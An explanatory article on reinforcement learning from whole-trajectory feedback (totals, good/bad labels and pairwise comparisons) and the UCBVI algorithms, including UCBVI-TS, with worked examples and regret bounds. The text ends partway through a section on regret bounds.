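# Reinforcement learning from labels on whole trajectories, and the UCBVI algorithms built for it

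## What it means to label a whole trajectory

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) gets better at a task by acting and receiving feedback. In the textbook version, the learner receives a number, called the reward, after every action. Many tasks do not provide these rewards. Someone who watches a robot fold laundry can judge the pile afterwards, but has no obvious way to score the fortieth movement of the gripper.

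Instead of labeling each step, one can label the whole trajectory, which is the full record of states and actions in one attempt. The label may be the total reward, a rating of good or bad, or the result of a comparison with another trajectory. Since about 2020, theorists have studied what a learner can still guarantee with so little feedback, partly by adapting UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduced that algorithm for the ordinary setting, with a reward at every step. The best-known practical use of whole-trajectory labels is training language models on comparisons of whole answers.

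### Episodes, policies and regret

The usual mathematical model is the episodic Markov decision process. Each episode lasts H steps, and H is called the horizon. At each step the learner sees a state s and picks an action a, and the environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A trajectory is the sequence τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H).

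A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far in the episode. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns in an episode, averaged over the randomness in the environment.

Theorists measure learning in two ways. Regret adds up what the learner loses by not playing the best policy from the start. If V* is the best possible value and V_k is the value of the policy played in episode k, then over K episodes (with the same starting state each time)

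Regret(K) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K).

Sample complexity is the number of episodes the learner needs to find a policy whose value is within ε of V*. It is closely related to regret. If regret over K episodes grows like √K, the average regret per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so getting that average down to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes.

Bounds on either quantity usually use Õ notation, which omits constant and logarithmic factors. This makes them easier to read but can hide large constants, such as the 2,500 in one of the UCBVI bounds of Azar and colleagues.

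### Four kinds of feedback

In all four cases below, the learner still sees the states it passes through and the actions it takes, and only the information about reward changes.

| Feedback | What the learner receives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step reward | H numbers, one after each action | Rewards of actions it did not take |
| Total | One number, the sum of the H rewards | How the sum divides among the steps |
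| Good/bad label | One bit per trajectory | The division among steps, and how good or how bad |
| Pairwise comparison | One bit per pair of trajectories | The division among steps, the size of the gap, and whether either trajectory was any good |

(Work on language models calls the per-step reward a process reward and a single score at the end an outcome reward.)

The reasons for asking only for the total are mostly practical. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) call scoring every state and action of an autonomous drive a "Sisyphean" task, which a human rater might refuse or take too long to finish. Giving one score for the whole drive is much less work. They also describe a user interface with several stages, where users who are repeatedly asked for ratings can grow impatient and rate the interface lower as a result. Asking only for the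 total does lose information, because the step rewards generally can't be recovered from their sum.

The clothes-folding robot comes from *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022), which argues that designing a useful reward for each movement is hard, while checking whether the clothes ended up folded is fairly easy. The learner therefore gets a single good/bad label at the end. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such labels are quick and easy for people working alongside robots to give, but each carries so little information that training needs more of them. Sometimes the label is used because it is what someone recorded. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) mentions records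 of whether a patient recovered or whether a checker accepted a proof.

A pairwise comparison also removes the absolute scale. In *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), the learner runs two policies, produces two trajectories and receives one bit indicating which was better. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) points out that anyone who knows the rewards can reconstruct the preferences, but that preferences fix the rewards only up to a constant. Adding 10 to the score of every trajectory, for example, changes no comparison. The learner can still find the best policy available, but it may have no way to tell whether that policy is acceptable.

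A label can also cover part of a trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each episode into m equal segments and gives one label per segment. If each label is the segment's total reward, m = H is ordinary reinforcement learning and m = 1 gives a single total for the whole trajectory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that using more segments hardly matters when the labels are totals, but shrinks the regret bound by an exponential factor when they are binary. Summing the rewards therefore seems to hurt learning less than reducing the sum to one bit.

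### From scores to probabilities

Human verdicts are inconsistent, so a theory of good/bad labels or comparisons needs a rule that links a hidden score to the chance of each answer. The usual choice is the logistic function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which turns any number into a probability: σ(0) = 0.5, σ(1) ≈ 0.73, σ(5) ≈ 0.993. In the model of Chatterji and colleagues, a trajectory with hidden score x earns the label "good" with probability σ(x). For comparisons the input is the difference between two scores. Writing s(τ) for the score of a trajectory,

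P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is used to infer scores from paired contests of any sort. A score gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring trajectory 73% of the time, and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. Chess ratings work the same way, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes, and a gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

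The curve flattens at both ends, which causes many later difficulties. Moving from a gap of 5 to a gap of 6 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998, and a learner would need many hundreds of answers to detect the difference. The model also overestimates how reliable people are. Raters sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This lowers the probability at a gap of 5 to about 0.94.

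Papers do not quite agree on which one-bit label is less informative, a good/bad label on one trajectory or a preference between two. Chatterji and colleagues describe their good/bad label as weaker than a preference, while Pacchiano and colleagues say that comparisons add a difficulty that labels on single trajectories do not have. Both have a point, because each label carries information the other lacks. Suppose two trajectories have scores of 6 and 7. Each is labeled "good" more than 99.7% of the time, so those labels barely separate them, but a direct comparison picks the better one 73% of the time. If both scores drop by 12, to −6 and −5, the comparison behaves exactly as before, and only the good/bad labels show that both trajectories are terrible.

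### Are comparisons really easier to give?

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people than numerical scores "in some domains". The best direct evidence among these works comes from an older study that did not involve trajectories. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each, on tasks such as guessing ages from photographs. Some workers gave numbers, while others saw the same items in pairs and chose the larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks, but the margins varied widely. For distances between cities, the error was 17% with direct comparison and 46% with numbers, and the median times for the task were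 84 and 305 seconds. For advertising taglines, which have no true rating, the researchers measured error as disagreement among workers, and it was 29% with direct comparison and 31% with numbers.

People do not seem to compare items by first scoring each one in their heads. But a comparison gives only one bit of information, while a score can give several, and Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons work better than scores only when their noise is low enough to make up for the missing information.

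More recent studies with robots and simulated control tasks are small and favor ratings instead. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectory segments and on the whole did not find it difficult. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), comparing every pair of robot configurations required 153 comparisons, but participants completed about 41 before a 30-minute limit and were badly fatigued. This is stronger evidence against comparing every pair than against comparisons in general, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items and a sensible learner would not ask about all of them. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of generated gestures, recommends ratings when there are more than three conditions to compare, for much the same reason. A single comparison is probably easier than a single score, but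 whether a person can teach a learner more in an hour with comparisons depends on the task and on which pairs the learner shows.

### Credit assignment

With any label on a whole trajectory, the learner faces the credit assignment problem of working out which actions deserve the credit or the blame. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses the standard example of chess, where the reward is +1, −1 or 0 at the end of the game and the last move is unlikely to be the whole reason for a win.

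Delay is a problem even when every step has a reward, because an action that earns no reward now may lead to a state with a high reward later. Ordinary algorithms handle this by working backwards from the end of the episode, passing the value of later states to earlier ones. A trajectory label adds a second problem, aggregation, because the backward calculation needs a reward for each step and the learner has only one number for all of them. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that many different combinations of actions could have led to the same outcome.

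Long episodes make it harder to assign credit to individual steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this problem in language-model training, reports a software-engineering set-up that averages about 64 turns per attempt. If training spreads the final result evenly over the episode, a wrong step at turn 3 of a failed attempt gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct steps after it.

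### Sums and histories

The most convenient assumption about the hidden score is that it is a sum of rewards, one per step, each depending only on the current state and action. Efroni and colleagues make this assumption. The unknowns are then one number per state–action pair, and every trajectory that passes through a pair gives some evidence about that pair's number.

Real judgements of a trajectory need not be sums of step rewards that depend only on the current state. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built a navigation task in which treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key. The state records only the agent's position, so standing on the treasure can be worth something or nothing in the same state, and no reward that depends on position alone can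 reproduce the labels. The task's reward is called non-Markovian because it depends on history that the state doesn't record. Ren and Xie give another example, a task that succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so the outcome is a product of step results rather than a sum.

When the label depends on history, the best policy may have to depend on it too. An agent without the key should fetch it, while an agent with the key should head for the treasure, even from the same spot. The usual fix is to add the missing memory to the state. If the state includes "has the key", the reward is Markovian again and ordinary methods apply. Because it can be hard to know what to add, Early and colleagues trained a recurrent network to infer it from labelled trajectories. Agents that used the result did as well as agents with access to the true hidden information, or better. The labels came from a program,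 though, so it is unclear how well this works with labels from people. Adding the whole history to the state is impractical for a learner with limited data, because 10 states and 4 actions make 40 state–action pairs but 64,000 possible three-step histories.

Memory can matter even when the hidden scores do add up. Chatterji and colleagues ask the learner to maximise the chance of the label "good", and the logistic curve bends. Suppose the learner reaches its last decision, always in the same state, with a hidden score of either +2 or −2 behind it. A safe action adds nothing. A risky action adds 2 or subtracts 2 with equal chance. The expected total is the same either way, but the chance of a "good" label is not:

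| Score so far | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

A learner should take fewer risks when it is ahead and more when it is behind. A Markov policy cannot adjust this way, because the current state does not include the score so far. This problem does not arise if the goal is to maximize the expected score itself, which is how Pacchiano and colleagues measure success in their work on comparisons. The best policy in their setting may still need memory, but only because they allow scores that are not sums over steps.

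### A three-step example

A very small problem makes it possible to count what each kind of feedback is worth. An episode has three steps. At each step the learner chooses left (L) or right (R), and it moves on to the next step whichever it picks. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible trajectories, from LLL to RRR, and six step rewards, all unknown to the learner. Nothing is random. Let the true rewards be these:

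| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The best trajectory is RLR, with a total of 1.9, and the worst is LRL, with 0.8.

With per-step rewards, the learner needs two episodes to see all six rewards, since each episode shows only three. It plays LLL and sees 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, then plays RRR and sees 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. From the third episode on, it picks the action with the larger reward at each step, which gives RLR. Its total regret is (1.9 − 1.2) + (1.9 − 1.5) = 1.1, however many more episodes it plays. Any other pair of opposite trajectories, such as LRL and RLR, would give the same regret, because together they also collect each of the six rewards exactly once.

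A longer horizon does not change the number of episodes needed. With thirty steps, there are 60 step rewards and more than a billion trajectories, but two episodes are still enough.

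## UCBVI when every step has a reward

The three-step example was easy because nothing in it was random and the learner reached every step whatever it did. Most problems lack at least one of these properties. Jamieson's lecture slides, *Online Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with a "combination lock". At each of H steps, one of A actions moves the learner forward, and any other leaves it in a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward comes after the last correct action. A learner that picks actions at random succeeds with probability (1/A)^H, so with two actions and thirty steps it needs about a billion episodes on average to see a single reward.

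Testing every policy separately is also inefficient. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, there are A^(SH) deterministic Markov policies, and most of the data about one policy is also data about others. Janson's *UCB-VI* (2024) gives an example with two states, two actions and two steps. A learner that has often played "always action 1" and "always action 2" can already estimate the value of "action 1, then action 2", which it has never played. UCBVI uses this shared data by keeping records for each of the S × A state–action pairs instead of for each policy.

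### The algorithm

Value iteration is the standard way to find the best policy when the transition probabilities are known. It starts at the last step and works backwards, computing how much each state is worth from there on. UCBVI does the same with estimated probabilities and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Before each episode, the learner goes through these steps:

1. It counts N(s, a), the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′), the number of times this led to s′.
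2. It estimates the transition probabilities as P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).
3. It computes a bonus b(s, a) = c · H · √(log(1/δ) / N(s, a)), where c is a constant and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. In the full version the logarithm also contains S, A and the number of steps.
4. It plans backwards from the last step, setting V̂ₕ₊₁ to zero after step H:

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = min{ H, r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) + b(s, a) }

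V̂ₕ(s) = the largest Q̂ₕ(s, a) over all actions a.

The learner then plays one episode, always choosing the action with the largest Q̂, and starts again with the new data. The reward for each step, r(s, a), is between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most H. A state-action pair that the learner has never tried gets the maximum value H. Azar and colleagues assume that the learner knows r in advance and must learn only the transitions.

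One UCBVI planning pass takes about as much computation as solving a problem whose transitions are known, and the learner can skip most passes by replanning only after it has collected enough new data.

### One planning pass by hand

Suppose an episode has three steps and starts in a valley. In the valley, the learner can stay and earn a reward of 0.4, or try to climb a hill and earn nothing. On the hill, it can only rest, which earns 1 per step. This example uses a bonus of 2/√N, which is far smaller than the theory requires but keeps the numbers readable. After 40 episodes, or 120 steps, the learner has the following records.

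| State and action | Reward | Visits | Where it led | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley, stay | 0.4 | 100 | Valley every time | 0.2 |
| Valley, climb | 0 | 16 | Hill 4 times, valley 12 times | 0.5 |
| Hill, rest | 1 | 4 | Hill every time | 1.0 |

Each entry below is the reward, plus the estimated value of the next state, plus the bonus. The learner fills in step 3 first.

| Step | Valley, stay | Valley, climb | Hill, rest |
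|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 + (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.6) + 0.5 = 1.45 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, cut to 3 |
| 1 | 0.4 + 1.45 + 0.2 = 2.05 | 0 + (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1.45) + 0.5 ≈ 2.34 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, cut to 3 |

The learner therefore climbs at step 1, and tries again at step 2 if the first attempt fails. Without bonuses, the same calculation at step 1 gives 1.2 for staying and 1.1 for climbing, so the learner would stay.

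Suppose a climb really succeeds 40% of the time, but the learner has been unlucky. Climbing at step 1 is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. A learner without bonuses would stay in the valley, collect no new data about climbing and lose 0.08 in every episode from then on. UCBVI keeps climbing until the bonuses are too small to make up for a poor estimate.

Part of the advantage of climbing comes from the hill's bonus, which the backward pass carries to the valley. UCBVI copes with the combination lock in the same way. The bonus at a rarely visited state raises the value of the actions that lead towards it, even several steps earlier, so the learner goes there on purpose.

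With the constants from the proofs, learning would start much more slowly. The simple bonus of Azar and colleagues is 7HL/√N, where L = ln(5SAT/δ) and T is the total number of steps. In the valley problem, with 10,000 episodes planned and δ = 0.05, this bonus alone exceeds the cap of 3 until a pair has about 13,000 visits. In *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) proved that 2HL/√N is enough, with a slightly larger L, which lowers the number of visits to about 1,200.

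### Why optimism works

The proof first shows that, with high probability, V̂ is never below the true best value. Let Vₕ* denote the best value achievable from step h on, and P·V the average of V over the next state. Using P̂ in place of P replaces the true average of Vₕ₊₁* with an average of N samples, each between 0 and H. By Hoeffding's inequality, the resulting error is at most about H√(log(1/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − δ. Making this bound hold for every pair, step and episode at once only increases the logarithm. The bonus is at least as large as this error.

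The rest is an induction that runs backwards, like the planning. After the last step, both values are zero. If V̂ₕ₊₁ is at least Vₕ₊₁* in every state, then

Qₕ*(s, a) = r(s, a) + P·Vₕ₊₁* ≤ r(s, a) + P̂·Vₕ₊₁* + b(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) + P̂·V̂ₕ₊₁ + b(s, a).

The first inequality holds because the bonus is at least as large as the estimation error, and the second holds by assumption. The cap preserves the bound because no true value exceeds H. So Q̂ₕ is at least Qₕ* for every action, and V̂ₕ is at least Vₕ*.

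The learner's loss in episode k, V* − V_k, is therefore at most V̂₁ − V_k, the gap between what the learner expected of its policy and what that policy is really worth. The unknown best policy has dropped out of the calculation. If the gap is small, the policy is close to the best one. If it is large, the policy must be visiting pairs with large bonuses, as Janson points out, and the learner is about to find out more about them. To see why, compare the two values one step at a time:

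gap at step h = b(s, a) + (P̂ − P)·V̂ₕ₊₁ + average gap at step h + 1.

Repeating this for every step turns the gap into a sum of bonuses and estimation errors along the path that the policy takes.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the estimation error for a fixed function such as Vₕ₊₁*, but the learner computed V̂ₕ₊₁ from the same data as P̂. Jamieson first handles this by bounding the error for all possible value functions at once, which multiplies the regret bound by √S. Azar and colleagues avoid this factor by splitting V̂ₕ₊₁ into Vₕ₊₁* and the difference V̂ₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁*. The error on the first part is no larger than the bonus. The error on the second is at most 1/H of the next step's average gap, plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. Over H steps, the extra fractions multiply the total by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than e ≈ 2.72. The regret is therefore at most the sum of the bonuses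 on the visited path, up to a constant and some smaller terms.

That sum grows slowly. The j-th visit to a pair contributes a bonus proportional to 1/√j, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is less than 2√N. It is about 19 for N = 100 and about 199 for N = 10,000, so a hundred times as many visits make it only about ten times as large. Over K episodes the learner makes KH visits. Summed over all S × A pairs, the total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and then it is at most 2√(SAKH). Multiplying by the factor H in the bonus gives regret of order H^(3/2) √(SAK), which grows like the square root of the number of episodes.

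### A smaller bonus and the best possible bound

The Hoeffding bonus assumes that the value of the next state could be anywhere from 0 to H. Often it varies much less. Staying in the valley always leads back to the valley, so more data about where it leads would change nothing. Azar and colleagues therefore give a second bonus, based on Bernstein's inequality, whose main term is

√(8L · Var(V̂ₕ₊₁) / N(s, a)),

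where Var is the variance of the next state's estimated value under P̂. For climbing at step 1, the next value is 3 with probability 0.25 and 1.45 with probability 0.75, which gives a variance of 0.45. Values between 0 and 3 can have a variance of up to 2.25. The full bonus has two further terms that shrink faster. One of them is there because V̂ may vary less than V*, in which case the main term would be too small to guarantee optimism.

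The variances of the next state's value, summed over an episode, equal on average the variance of the total reward. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of order H². Bounding each step's variance separately, at order H², would give only a bound of order H³ for the sum over H steps. Using the smaller bound reduces the bound on the regret by a factor of √H, which is 10 when an episode has 100 steps.

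With L now equal to ln(5HSAT/δ), the two theorems of Azar and colleagues are:

- Hoeffding bonus: Regret(K) ≤ 20 H^(3/2) L √(SAK) + 250 H²S²AL²
- Bernstein bonus: Regret(K) ≤ 30 H L √(SAK) + 2500 H²S²AL² + 4 H^(3/2) √(KL)

Drago and colleagues found small errors in these statements, including a missing factor of e. The order of growth is unaffected.

The paper's abstract gives the second bound as √(HSAT), where T counts steps, so T = KH and the bound equals H√(SAK). Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, use T for the number of episodes and write the matching lower bound as √(H²SAT), which is also H√(SAK). Papers also differ on whether the transition probabilities may change from one step to the next. If they may, the learner has H times as many probabilities to estimate, and every bound grows by a factor of √H. In the table, each step's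 reward lies between 0 and 1, and logarithms and smaller terms are left out.

| | Same transitions at every step | Transitions may differ by step |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | H^(3/2) √(SAK) | H² √(SAK) |
| UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | H √(SAK) | H^(3/2) √(SAK) |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H √(SAK) | H^(3/2) √(SAK) |

The lower bound is minimax, meaning that every algorithm has regret at least this large on some problem. Domingues and colleagues build such problems by hiding one slightly better choice among many. The learner ends up in either a good state or a bad one. Only the good state gives a reward, of 1 per step, and the reward starts at a fixed step however early the learner arrives, so waiting before choosing loses no reward. Almost every choice leads to the good state half the time, but one action, taken in one particular state at one particular step, does so slightly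 more often. On the order of HSA combinations of step, state and action could be the better one, and the learner can tell them apart only by trying each many times.

UCBVI with the Bernstein bonus matches the lower bound only up to logarithmic factors, and only when K is large. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removes the logarithms for large K in the setting where transitions may differ by step. In its version of UCBVI, the logarithm inside the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so V̂ can fall below the true best value. The proof limits how far V̂ can fall below that value and how much this adds to the regret. Strict optimism is therefore a convenient way to prove a good bound, but the best known bound does not require it.

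For realistic numbers of episodes, the original guarantee is very weak. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the Bernstein bound exceeds KH, the most any learner could lose, until K reaches about 30 billion. The algorithm does much better than this bound. Drago and colleagues ran it on random problems with 3 states, 3 actions and 5 or 10 steps. In runs of a million episodes, the regret curve only began to flatten with the Hoeffding bonus, while both Bernstein versions had far lower regret. On RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer must keep going against the current to reach the main reward, their smaller Bernstein bonus cut regret by a factor of 1.87 compared with the original.

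Drago and colleagues consider UCBVI a practical choice for problems with small tables of states and actions. It doesn't work for a robot with a camera, because the robot almost never sees exactly the same image twice and nearly every visit count would stay at 0 or 1.

### Where the step rewards enter

UCBVI depends on per-step rewards in two places. The first is the term r(s, a) in the backward recursion. If the learner doesn't know the rewards in advance, it can average those it has received for each state-action pair. The error of that average is about H times smaller than the transition bonus, because a reward is at most 1 while a future value can be as large as H. If rewards are not random, one visit reveals the reward exactly, and *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) notes that learning them adds only a lower-order term to the regret. All of this requires the learner to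 receive each reward together with the state and action that earned it.

The second is the rule that a state's value is the reward for this step plus the value of what follows. The backward planning, the proof of optimism and the step-by-step breakdown of the gap all use this rule.

If the label gives only the total, the learner loses the first of these. When it reaches the hill on its first attempt and then rests twice, it receives 2 instead of 0, 1 and 1. If the label is only good or bad and the aim is to earn "good" as often as possible, the learner also loses the second, as in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action. In both cases it still has the visit counts, the estimated transitions and their bonuses.

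## UCBVI when only the total reward is seen

Because the learner still sees its own states and actions, every total gives it an equation. In the valley problem, a total of 2 for one climb and two rests means that

1 × r(climb) + 2 × r(rest) = 2.

Suppose that in another episode the first climb fails, the second succeeds and the learner rests once, for a total reward of 1. Then 2 × r(climb) + 1 × r(rest) = 1, and the only rewards that satisfy both equations are 0 for climbing and 1 for resting.

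Efroni and colleagues built a version of UCBVI on such equations. Let nₖ(s, a) be the number of times the learner took action a in state s during episode k, and let yₖ be the total it received. Then

yₖ = Σ nₖ(s, a) r(s, a) + noise,

where the sum runs over all S × A state–action pairs. The noise is there because the reward for a pair may vary from visit to visit. Efroni and colleagues assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, that the rewards vary independently of one another, and that the average r(s, a) depends only on the pair.

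### Four equations for six unknowns

The equations do not always pin down the step rewards. In the three-step example, every trajectory uses exactly one action from each step, and four episodes tell the learner all it can ever find out:

| Trajectory | Total | Change from LLL |
|---|---|---|
| LLL | 1.2 | – |
| RLL | 1.7 | +0.5 |
| LRL | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| LLR | 1.4 | +0.2 |

Choosing R instead of L adds 0.5 at step 1, subtracts 0.4 at step 2 and adds 0.2 at step 3. The total for RLR must therefore be 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.9, and the learner can work out the other three totals in the same way. But it cannot learn the six step rewards from any number of episodes, because raising both rewards at step 2 by 0.1 and lowering both at step 3 by 0.1 would leave all eight totals unchanged.

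The learner does not need to distinguish between two sets of step rewards that give every trajectory the same total. The value of a policy is the average total of the trajectories it may produce, weighted by their probabilities, so both sets give every policy the same value, even when the environment is random. Backward planning with either set finds the same best policy.

These four episodes have a total regret of 2.5, compared with 1.1 for the two episodes that were enough with per-step rewards. A learner that keeps each change that raises the total reward would instead play LLL, RLL, RRL and RLR, with a regret of 1.5. The difference in the number of episodes grows with the horizon. With thirty steps, working out all the totals takes 31 episodes instead of two.

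### Fitting rewards to noisy totals

With noise, the equations no longer agree exactly, so the learner looks for the rewards that fit them best. Write n·r for the sum of n(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs. The regularised least-squares estimate r̂ is the r that minimises

Σ (nₖ·r − yₖ)² + λ Σ r(s, a)²,

where the first sum runs over past episodes and the second over pairs. The solution is

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ nₖ yₖ, with M = λI + Σ nₖ nₖᵀ.

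The matrix M has a row and a column for every pair, and records how often pairs occurred together in an episode. The term with λ keeps M invertible when the data leave some rewards undetermined. Among all the rewards that fit equally well, it selects the smallest. Here is what the formula gives in the three-step example, with no noise and λ close to zero:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
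| L, true reward | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| L, estimate | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| R, true reward | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| R, estimate | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The estimates for step 2 are 0.25 too low and those for step 3 are 0.25 too high, but every trajectory total is correct.

The learner also needs to know how far to trust a predicted total. The uncertainty about a trajectory with visit counts n is

u(n) = √(nᵀ M⁻¹ n),

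which is about 1/√N if the learner has played that same trajectory N times. Efroni and colleagues show that, with high probability, the predicted total n·r̂ is within β·u(n) of the true average total, where after k episodes

β = ½ √(SAH · log(10(1 + kH²/λ)/δ)) + √(λSA).

The rewards that are still plausible form an ellipsoid around r̂, narrow in directions that the totals have measured often and wide in the others. In the three-step example, it stays wide in the direction that moves reward from step 2 to step 3. This does no harm because shifting reward this way leaves every total unchanged.

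### Why a reward bonus breaks the planning

Suppose first that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Let n_π be the average visit counts of policy π. An optimistic learner would choose the policy with the largest value of

n_π·r̂ + β·u(n_π).

OFUL, a standard algorithm for linear bandits (problems in which every choice is a list of numbers and its average reward is a weighted sum of them), uses this rule. The rule gives a good regret bound here, but nobody knows how to find the best policy efficiently in general.

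The uncertainty u belongs to a whole trajectory and cannot be split into bonuses for single steps. Suppose the learner in the three-step example has played only LLL and RRL, 100 times each. With λ = 3, the uncertainty is 0.10 for each of these trajectories but 0.58 for each of RLL and LRL, because the learner has never changed step 1 without also changing step 2. If each action at each step had its own bonus, the total bonus for LLL and RRL would equal the total for RLL and LRL, because the two pairs use the same actions at each step. But the uncertainties add up to 0.20 for the first pair and 1.16 for the second, so no such bonuses can match them.

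Backward planning works only when each reward belongs to a single step. Without backward planning, the learner has to maximise a convex (upward-curving) function of the average visit counts over all policies. A deterministic policy attains the maximum, but there can be A^(SH) deterministic policies, and a search that makes small improvements can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Efroni and colleagues note that problems of this type are NP-hard in general.

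### UCBVI-TS

Their solution is to replace the reward bonus with random noise. This is Thompson sampling, the "TS" in UCBVI-TS. Before each episode, the learner

1. estimates the transition probabilities from its visit counts, as in ordinary UCBVI;
2. computes r̂ from all past totals;
3. draws a list ξ of SA random numbers from a normal distribution with covariance v²M⁻¹, where v = 3√(SAH · log(10kH²/δ));
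4. gives each pair the reward r̂(s, a) + ξ(s, a) + b(s, a), where b is the count bonus for uncertain transitions, and plans backwards as usual.

It then plays the resulting policy for one episode and adds the new visit counts and total to its data.

Step 3 works because the random numbers are correlated. After 100 plays each of LLL and RRL, a draw usually changes the totals of those two trajectories much less than the totals of the other six. If a draw makes R look better than L at step 1, it usually makes R look worse than L at step 2 by about the same amount. These changes nearly cancel when the learner compares RRL with LLL, but they both favour taking R at step 1 and L at step 2, which the learner has never tried. The opposite draw favours L followed by R. The noise in any trajectory's total has standard deviation v·u(n), so it is large where a bonus would have been large. But each pair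 still has a single number as its reward, so ordinary planning can handle it.

A single draw is not always optimistic. The error in the estimated value of the best policy is at most β·u, and the noise has standard deviation v·u, where v is larger than β. The noise therefore makes up for the error in at least about 16% of episodes, the chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation. The proof has to show that this is often enough.

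*Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler method. The learner draws several sets of noise, plans with each and follows the plan with the highest estimated value. If each draw has a 16% chance of being optimistic, at least one of 50 is optimistic more than 99.9% of the time. The number of draws needs to grow only with the logarithm of K.

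They use this in linear Markov decision processes, where d known numbers describe each state–action pair and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those numbers. The regret is of order √(d⁵H⁷K) and does not depend on the number of states. The usual cap, which keeps every estimated value between 0 and H, would remove some of the noise at one step but leave the matching noise at another, so the two would no longer cancel. They instead use much wider limits that are symmetric around zero.

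With the constants from the proof, UCBVI-TS explores for a very long time. For example, with 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the total reward can't exceed 20. Even if the learner had played one trajectory a thousand times in a row, the noise in its predicted total would still have a standard deviation of about 11.

Computation is less of a problem. The slowest step, drawing the noise, takes about (SA)³ operations per episode. A second version of the algorithm updates M only when its determinant has grown by a chosen factor. If that factor is 2, the example above needs fewer than 760 updates in a million episodes, and the leading term of the regret bound does not change.

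### What the regret bounds cost

When the transitions are known and the learner is fully optimistic, its loss in an episode is at most 2β·u(n_π), by the same argument as for UCBVI. The proof must then show that these uncertainties cannot stay large. In a linear bandit, this follows from the elliptical potential lemma. Whenever the learner makes an uncertain choice, it gets data that reduces that uncertainty, so the sum of the uncertainties over K rounds grows only like √K.

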